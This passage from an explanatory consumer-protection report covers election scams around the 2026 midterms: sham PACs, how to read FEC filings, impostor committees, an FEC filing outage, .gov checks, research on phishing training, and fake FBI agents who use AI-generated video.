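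| Check registration at vote.gov | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks it |
| Report to the FBI | After the loss | After the loss | After the loss | After the loss |

### Unsolicited calls and messages

The FBI advised caution with unsolicited calls, texts, emails and surveys. This advice takes no research to follow and covers most of the ways scammers reach people. For example, anyone who hung up on Tunstall's robocalls lost nothing.

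But honest campaigns also raise money through unsolicited messages, and lawful voter registration groups send texts that look like scams, so people who follow the tip strictly will ignore these too. The tip also doesn't cover websites that donors find through a search.

NASCO (2024), the association of state charity officials, advises donors to choose a cause and research it before giving, instead of responding to a call or mailing. This rule is easier to apply, and the PAC spends less on fundraising, so more of the donation can go to its stated purpose. NASCO also warns donors not to rely on a committee's name.

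The people who most need the FBI's advice may be the least likely to follow it. In his newsletter, data4democracy, political scientist Adam Bonica compared more than 300 million donations with age data from voter lists. He identified 145 Democratic-aligned "spam PACs", his term for committees that send huge numbers of urgent appeals and spend much of what they raise on sending more. About 138,000 people, with an average age of 75, have each given to these PACs at least 100 times. They are less than 1 per cent of Democratic donors but supplied almost half of the $1.4 billion the PACs have raised since 2017. A 91-year-old woman in Indianapolis made over 25,000 donations, worth more than $250,000.

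A PAC on Bonica's list has not necessarily broken the law. Lawyers for Mothership Strategies, a fundraising firm, called his age estimates unreliable and said older people give more because they are more politically engaged and can better afford it. Even so, a general tip to be cautious is unlikely to be much help to someone who has already answered a hundred of these appeals.

### Donations that promise a profit

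The most dependable advice on the FBI's list is that a campaign donation is not an investment. Donors don't have to judge each offer, because any promise of profit on a donation is false.

The FBI's statement that donations will not be returned is slightly too strong. Committees sometimes refund contributions, and the FEC subtracts these refunds when it calculates how much they have raised. Someone who gave to a real committee by mistake can therefore ask for the money back, but will never get more than they gave.

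The tip works only if victims think of the payment as a donation, so an organiser who calls it a loan or a bet might still deceive someone who remembers the FBI's wording.

### Reading a committee's accounts

The FEC check takes more work than the other tips, and the FBI didn't explain how to do it. A donor can complete it in four steps.

1. Type the FEC's web address into the browser and search for the committee by its full name. Many PACs have similar names, so a near match is not enough.
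2. Open the registration and compare the committee's name, address and treasurer with what the caller or message said.
3. Open the latest financial report and find the summary page, which gives the cash at the start of the period, receipts (money in), disbursements (money out) and the cash left.
4. Look through the individual payments. The FEC's website lets users search them by recipient, purpose and amount.

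For example, the summary in a report published by the FEC (2026) for a committee called Public First shows that it began April 2026 with $445,842, received $3,410,150 over the next three months, spent $3,362,442 and had $493,550 left. Another column gives totals for the year so far, which donors could mistake for the three-month figures. The summary doesn't show what the money was spent on, which is why the last step matters.

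Suppose an invented PAC reports the following.

| | Amount | Share of money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| Paid to fundraisers | $880,000 | 88% |
| Paid for compliance | $30,000 | 3% |
| Given to candidates | $40,000 | 4% |
| Spent independently on races | $20,000 | 2% |
| Left at the end | $30,000 | 3% |

The PAC spent $910,000, or 91 per cent of the money it raised, on overhead (fundraising and compliance). It spent $60,000, or 6 per cent, on political activity, which is about $6 of a $100 donation. As a share of the $970,000 the PAC spent, overhead was about 94 per cent. Either method is reasonable, but a donor comparing two committees should use the same one for both.

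Only an ordinary PAC could file these figures, because a super PAC may not give money to candidates. For a super PAC, the relevant figure is independent expenditures, which are money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign.

### A police PAC in the FEC's records

Law Enforcement for a Safer America PAC is a real super PAC that has attracted complaints for years. CNN (2020) reported that its callers often targeted elderly people and used names such as the Police Officers Support Association. Many donors thought they were helping local officers, but none of the money went to police departments. At least seven police departments and a state attorney general had issued scam alerts or similar notices.

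Those donors might not have found the committee in FEC records under the name they heard on the phone. They would first have had to ask the caller which registered committee would receive the money.

The PAC raised $4.5 million in the year to June 2019 and spent about $4 million of it on fundraising and related costs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. ProPublica's *Law Enforcement For A Safer America Pac* shows that it raised another $2.8 million in the 2024 election cycle and usually files its reports on time. Filing on time therefore doesn't indicate how a committee spends its money.

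Annual figures from the FEC (2026) allow a comparison with other super PACs in 2025.

| Super PAC | Raised | Spent | Independent expenditures | Share of spending | Cash at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texans for a Conservative Majority | $18,535,286 | $14,802,050 | $13,313,435 | 90% | $5,083,195 |
| Law Enforcement for a Safer America | $2,632,931 | $2,660,779 | $213,880 | 8% | $83,303 |
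| America PAC | $48,221,137 | $50,168,678 | $87,134 | 0.2% | $275,108 |
| Leading the Future | $50,310,579 | $11,039,408 | $0 | 0% | $39,271,172 |
| Fairshake | $132,830,887 | $6,032,166 | $0 | 0% | $191,042,919 |

The police PAC spent about 8 per cent of its money on independent expenditures, including $40,000 that it reported in an August notice published by the FEC (2025). The annual table does not show what the other roughly $2.4 million paid for, so a donor would have to read the list of payments to find out.

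### A low share is not proof

The police PAC did better in 2025 than three much larger super PACs if judged only by the share spent on independent expenditures. Fairshake and Leading the Future reported none, but they were holding large reserves a year before the midterms. A super PAC can also give money to another super PAC that buys the adverts, in which case only the second one reports an independent expenditure.

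America PAC, Elon Musk's group, had spent almost everything it had. But that column covers only federal races, and the group had campaigned heavily in Wisconsin's state Supreme Court election that spring. The column would also leave out canvassing that doesn't support or oppose a particular federal candidate.

High overheads are more worrying when a committee also has little cash left and raises its money from small donors. But the accounts don't show what callers promised, so a donor has to compare the spending with the fundraising appeal.

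A good spending ratio can also mislead, because committees describe their own spending. A network of Democratic PACs connected to the Progressive Turnout Project had raised over $390 million from individuals by the end of 2025. Bonica estimated that $249 million of this, or 64 per cent, went on fundraising. The group's lawyers put the figure at $177 million, or about 45 per cent, and said more than half of the group's budget went to contacting voters.

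About $48 million of the difference came from Facebook adverts. The group had reported them as "digital organizing", so a donor who trusted the label would have counted them as political work, but Bonica found that almost all of them asked for money. An advert can both organise supporters and ask for money, so the right label is partly a matter of judgement. Bonica published the investigation himself after The New York Times decided not to run it and he rejected The Bulwark's edits. He says that none of the organisations he contacted found an error in the underlying FEC records.

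Some committees' payments are even harder to trace. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes the centre's complaint against Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas. The complaint alleges that his committee reported over 99 per cent of its 2026 spending as payments to one company, which the centre could not find in any state's corporate records. This is an allegation about a candidate's committee, not a finding of fraud against donors, but a sham PAC could hide the final recipients of its money in the same way.

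A filing can also be entirely false. AllSides' *The bizarro tale of a phantom super PAC* (2020) describes a registered super PAC, Americans for Progressive Action USA, that reported paying well-known advertising firms. Six of the ad makers and platforms it listed had never heard of it, including a Democratic consulting firm that had supposedly received $318,000. Anyone relying on the filings would have thought the committee was spending heavily on adverts.

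### Why impostors pass the FEC check

The biggest weakness of the FEC check is that it can't expose a scammer impersonating a real PAC, because that PAC is registered. A victim who looks it up will be more reassured if it has a good record.

The donor must therefore also contact the committee using details found independently. Committees can list a website and email address when they register, and an impostor can't change those details on someone else's registration. A phone number in the message or on caller ID is no use for this because scammers can fake either. Search results can also be misleading. The FBI tells people looking for IC3's website to type the address themselves and avoid sponsored results, which are often paid imitations.

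Going to the committee's own website also protects donors if a thief is sending appeals from its real email account.

This step does nothing against a registered scam PAC, which controls the website and phone number on its registration. Donors therefore need to check the accounts as well as the contact details.

New committees may have no financial reports to check. A super PAC can register a few weeks before an election and spend unlimited amounts before its first report is due, CNN reported. One such group, Lead Left PAC, spent $1.4 million against a Democratic candidate in a Pennsylvania House district. With good timing, a committee can delay its first report until after the vote. Donors can't tell from an empty record whether a committee is legitimate, so the safest response is to wait or give to an established one.

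Committees that raise money only for state or local races usually register with the state, so they may not appear in the FEC's records. A donor who can't find a committee supporting a candidate for governor there should search the state's campaign finance records before assuming the committee is fake.

### The filing outage of October 2026

Eleven days after the FBI told donors to use the FEC's records, part of the FEC's system went offline. Late on Monday 26 October, the FEC posted a notice about major outages in electronic filing. That night, an FEC officer told firms that handle campaign accounts that a "bad actor" had tried to breach the agency's systems, according to an email described in *Cyberattack concealed political spending by big donors before US midterm elections* (Kopecki, 2026). Electronic filing returned on the night of Wednesday 28 October.

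During the outage, super PACs could not file the reports due within 24 or 48 hours of certain independent expenditures. Super PACs and other outside groups had spent an average of more than $50 million a day in the week before the outage, so voters temporarily could not see a lot of late spending.

An FEC spokesman told Newsweek that the public could still search past reports. Silverman (2026) reports in *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt* that the agency had not confirmed an attack or said whether anyone had got into its systems.

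The outage probably made little difference to someone checking for a sham PAC. Signs such as years of high fundraising costs would be in older reports, and a committee formed in October would have had little to disclose. Some donors may not have tried to search because they had heard the FEC was "offline."

### What vote.gov and .gov addresses can do

Visitors to the federal website vote.gov choose their state and follow a link to its official site, where they can register or check their registration. Vote.gov does not hold voters' records itself. Someone who starts at vote.gov instead of clicking a link in a text never sees the counterfeit page.

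Checking their registration can also reassure voters, since anyone who finds an active registration knows the text was wrong. Finding no registration doesn't make the text trustworthy, because a scammer who sends the same claim to thousands of people will sometimes be right by chance.

A .gov address belongs to an official US government organisation, according to a notice at the top of the FEC's website. Scammers can't simply buy one as they can a .com. But the .gov must come at the very end of the site's name, just before the first single slash. If another ending follows it, the site may belong to anyone.

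The same notice says a padlock or "https" means the visitor has connected safely to the .gov site. On other sites, these signs show only that the connection is encrypted. A counterfeit page can have both and can also copy the notice. The sender's address shown in an email is weaker evidence than a web address. The suspicious Rhode Island email, for example, appeared to come from a .gov address.

Some county election offices still use .com or .org addresses. Voters who are unsure about an address can check whether the state's official site links to it.

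### Do warnings and training change behaviour?

There seems to be no study of whether the October warning changed people's behavior. Research on phishing training suggests that any effect was modest, although most of that research was done in workplaces.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. On average, trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees'. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who hadn't.

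The message's subject mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked a link about updating a password, but about 31 per cent clicked one about a holiday policy change. If voters behave similarly, a well-timed message about their registration could fool many people who would spot an ordinary scam.

Lain and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training that appeared after someone clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make employees more resistant and may have made some more vulnerable. Warnings attached to suspicious emails helped. The October warning is closer to the training than to the attached warnings, because people had to read it beforehand and remember it when a message arrived.

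Education about financial fraud has had better results. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke and colleagues, 2022) found that short online lessons made people less interested in fraudulent investments, although the effect faded without a reminder. This is more encouraging for the FBI's advice on investment pools, which is one simple rule. But the participants judged hypothetical offers, with no pressure to pay from someone they trusted.

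### Weaker links between federal and state officials

Voters also depend on officials to pass on warnings. In every federal election cycle from 2018 to 2024, CISA shared information with state and local officials, briefed reporters every few hours and taught the public about foreign disinformation. The day before the 2026 vote, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the agency would be "largely absent" on election day. The Times said this weakened the federal government's ability to help states deal with problems such as online hoaxes.

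In August, Democratic election officials criticised Homeland Security leaders for weak support (Nissenbaum, 2026, *I don’t trust you*). CISA later offered more help, but it came too late for some officials, who said staff cuts had damaged working relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day.

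The Brennan Center reported that the FBI had also closed a task force that investigated foreign deception and shared information with state and local officials and social media companies. The day before the FBI's fraud warning, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weaker cooperation with states and industry.

These reports are mostly about hacking and foreign influence, and none identifies a voter who lost money because a scam warning came late. The FBI and CISA still published their alerts, and states such as Rhode Island and Louisiana warned voters about suspicious messages themselves. Any harm was probably greatest in small counties, where officials may have had fewer people to ask about a strange text.

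### After paying or giving away data

The October warning told victims to report the scam but didn't mention calling their bank or freezing their credit, which may matter more in the first few hours.

Someone who has paid should call the bank or card company first, using the number on the card or a statement, and ask it to stop or dispute the payment. Card payments are usually easier to reverse than wire transfers, gift cards or cryptocurrency. The bank may be less helpful with a registered scam PAC, because the donor agreed to pay the committee that received the money. These donors should at least check that they haven't signed up for repeat payments. They can also complain to the FEC, but it can't resolve an enforcement case until it has a quorum.

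People who have given away a Social Security number should freeze their credit with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three main credit bureaus. A freeze stops most lenders from seeing the person's credit file, so a thief will find it hard to open an account in that name. It is free, and the person can lift it before applying for a loan. It does not protect existing accounts or stop someone from filing a false tax return. Anyone who entered a password should change it everywhere they use it, and anyone who tried to register to vote on a phony site should register through the state's official site.

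The FBI asked people reporting a scam to include details such as phone numbers and websites, and to say how the contact began, what they were told to do, what they gave and how they paid. Victims should therefore keep their messages and payment records, even embarrassing ones. Reporting a scam doesn't guarantee that they will get their money back.

Victims aged 60 or over may still be able to get help with the form from the Elder Justice Hotline (833-372-8311). The October warning doesn't list the hotline, but the FBI included it in a warning three months earlier.

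### Fake FBI agents

That earlier warning was about criminals who pose as FBI staff to steal from fraud victims again. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* dates the warning to 20 July 2026. Almost all complainants said the impostors claimed to have recovered their money or offered to help recover it.

In one version, a victim recognises the scam and tells the scammers that he or she will report them to the FBI. A supposed agent then contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger, moves the conversation to Telegram and sends a link to "update" the complaint. The link may install malicious software or collect more financial details. The agent is believable because the victim has just decided to contact the FBI.

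Another version uses AI-generated video of a senior FBI leader telling victims to file a complaint on a copy of IC3's website. The copy's form is shorter than the real one and asks only for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. Clicking any other link returns the visitor to the home page. After submitting the form, the victim gets a reference number and a promise that someone will be in touch. The scammers then have the victim's contact details and a rough figure for how much the victim lost before.

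Some of the FBI's advice on spotting these fakes is already weak. The FBI told people to look for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and poor graphics, but acknowledged in the same warning that AI-generated content is often hard to identify. It gives more useful advice about IC3, which has no social media accounts and never refers victims to a company that charges for recovering money.

The rule that IC3 never contacts victims is easy to misread. FBI agents from a local field office, or other police officers, may still contact someone who has filed a complaint, so a call from an agent could be genuine. To check, the victim can hang up, find the field office's number on the FBI's official website and ask whether the agent works there.
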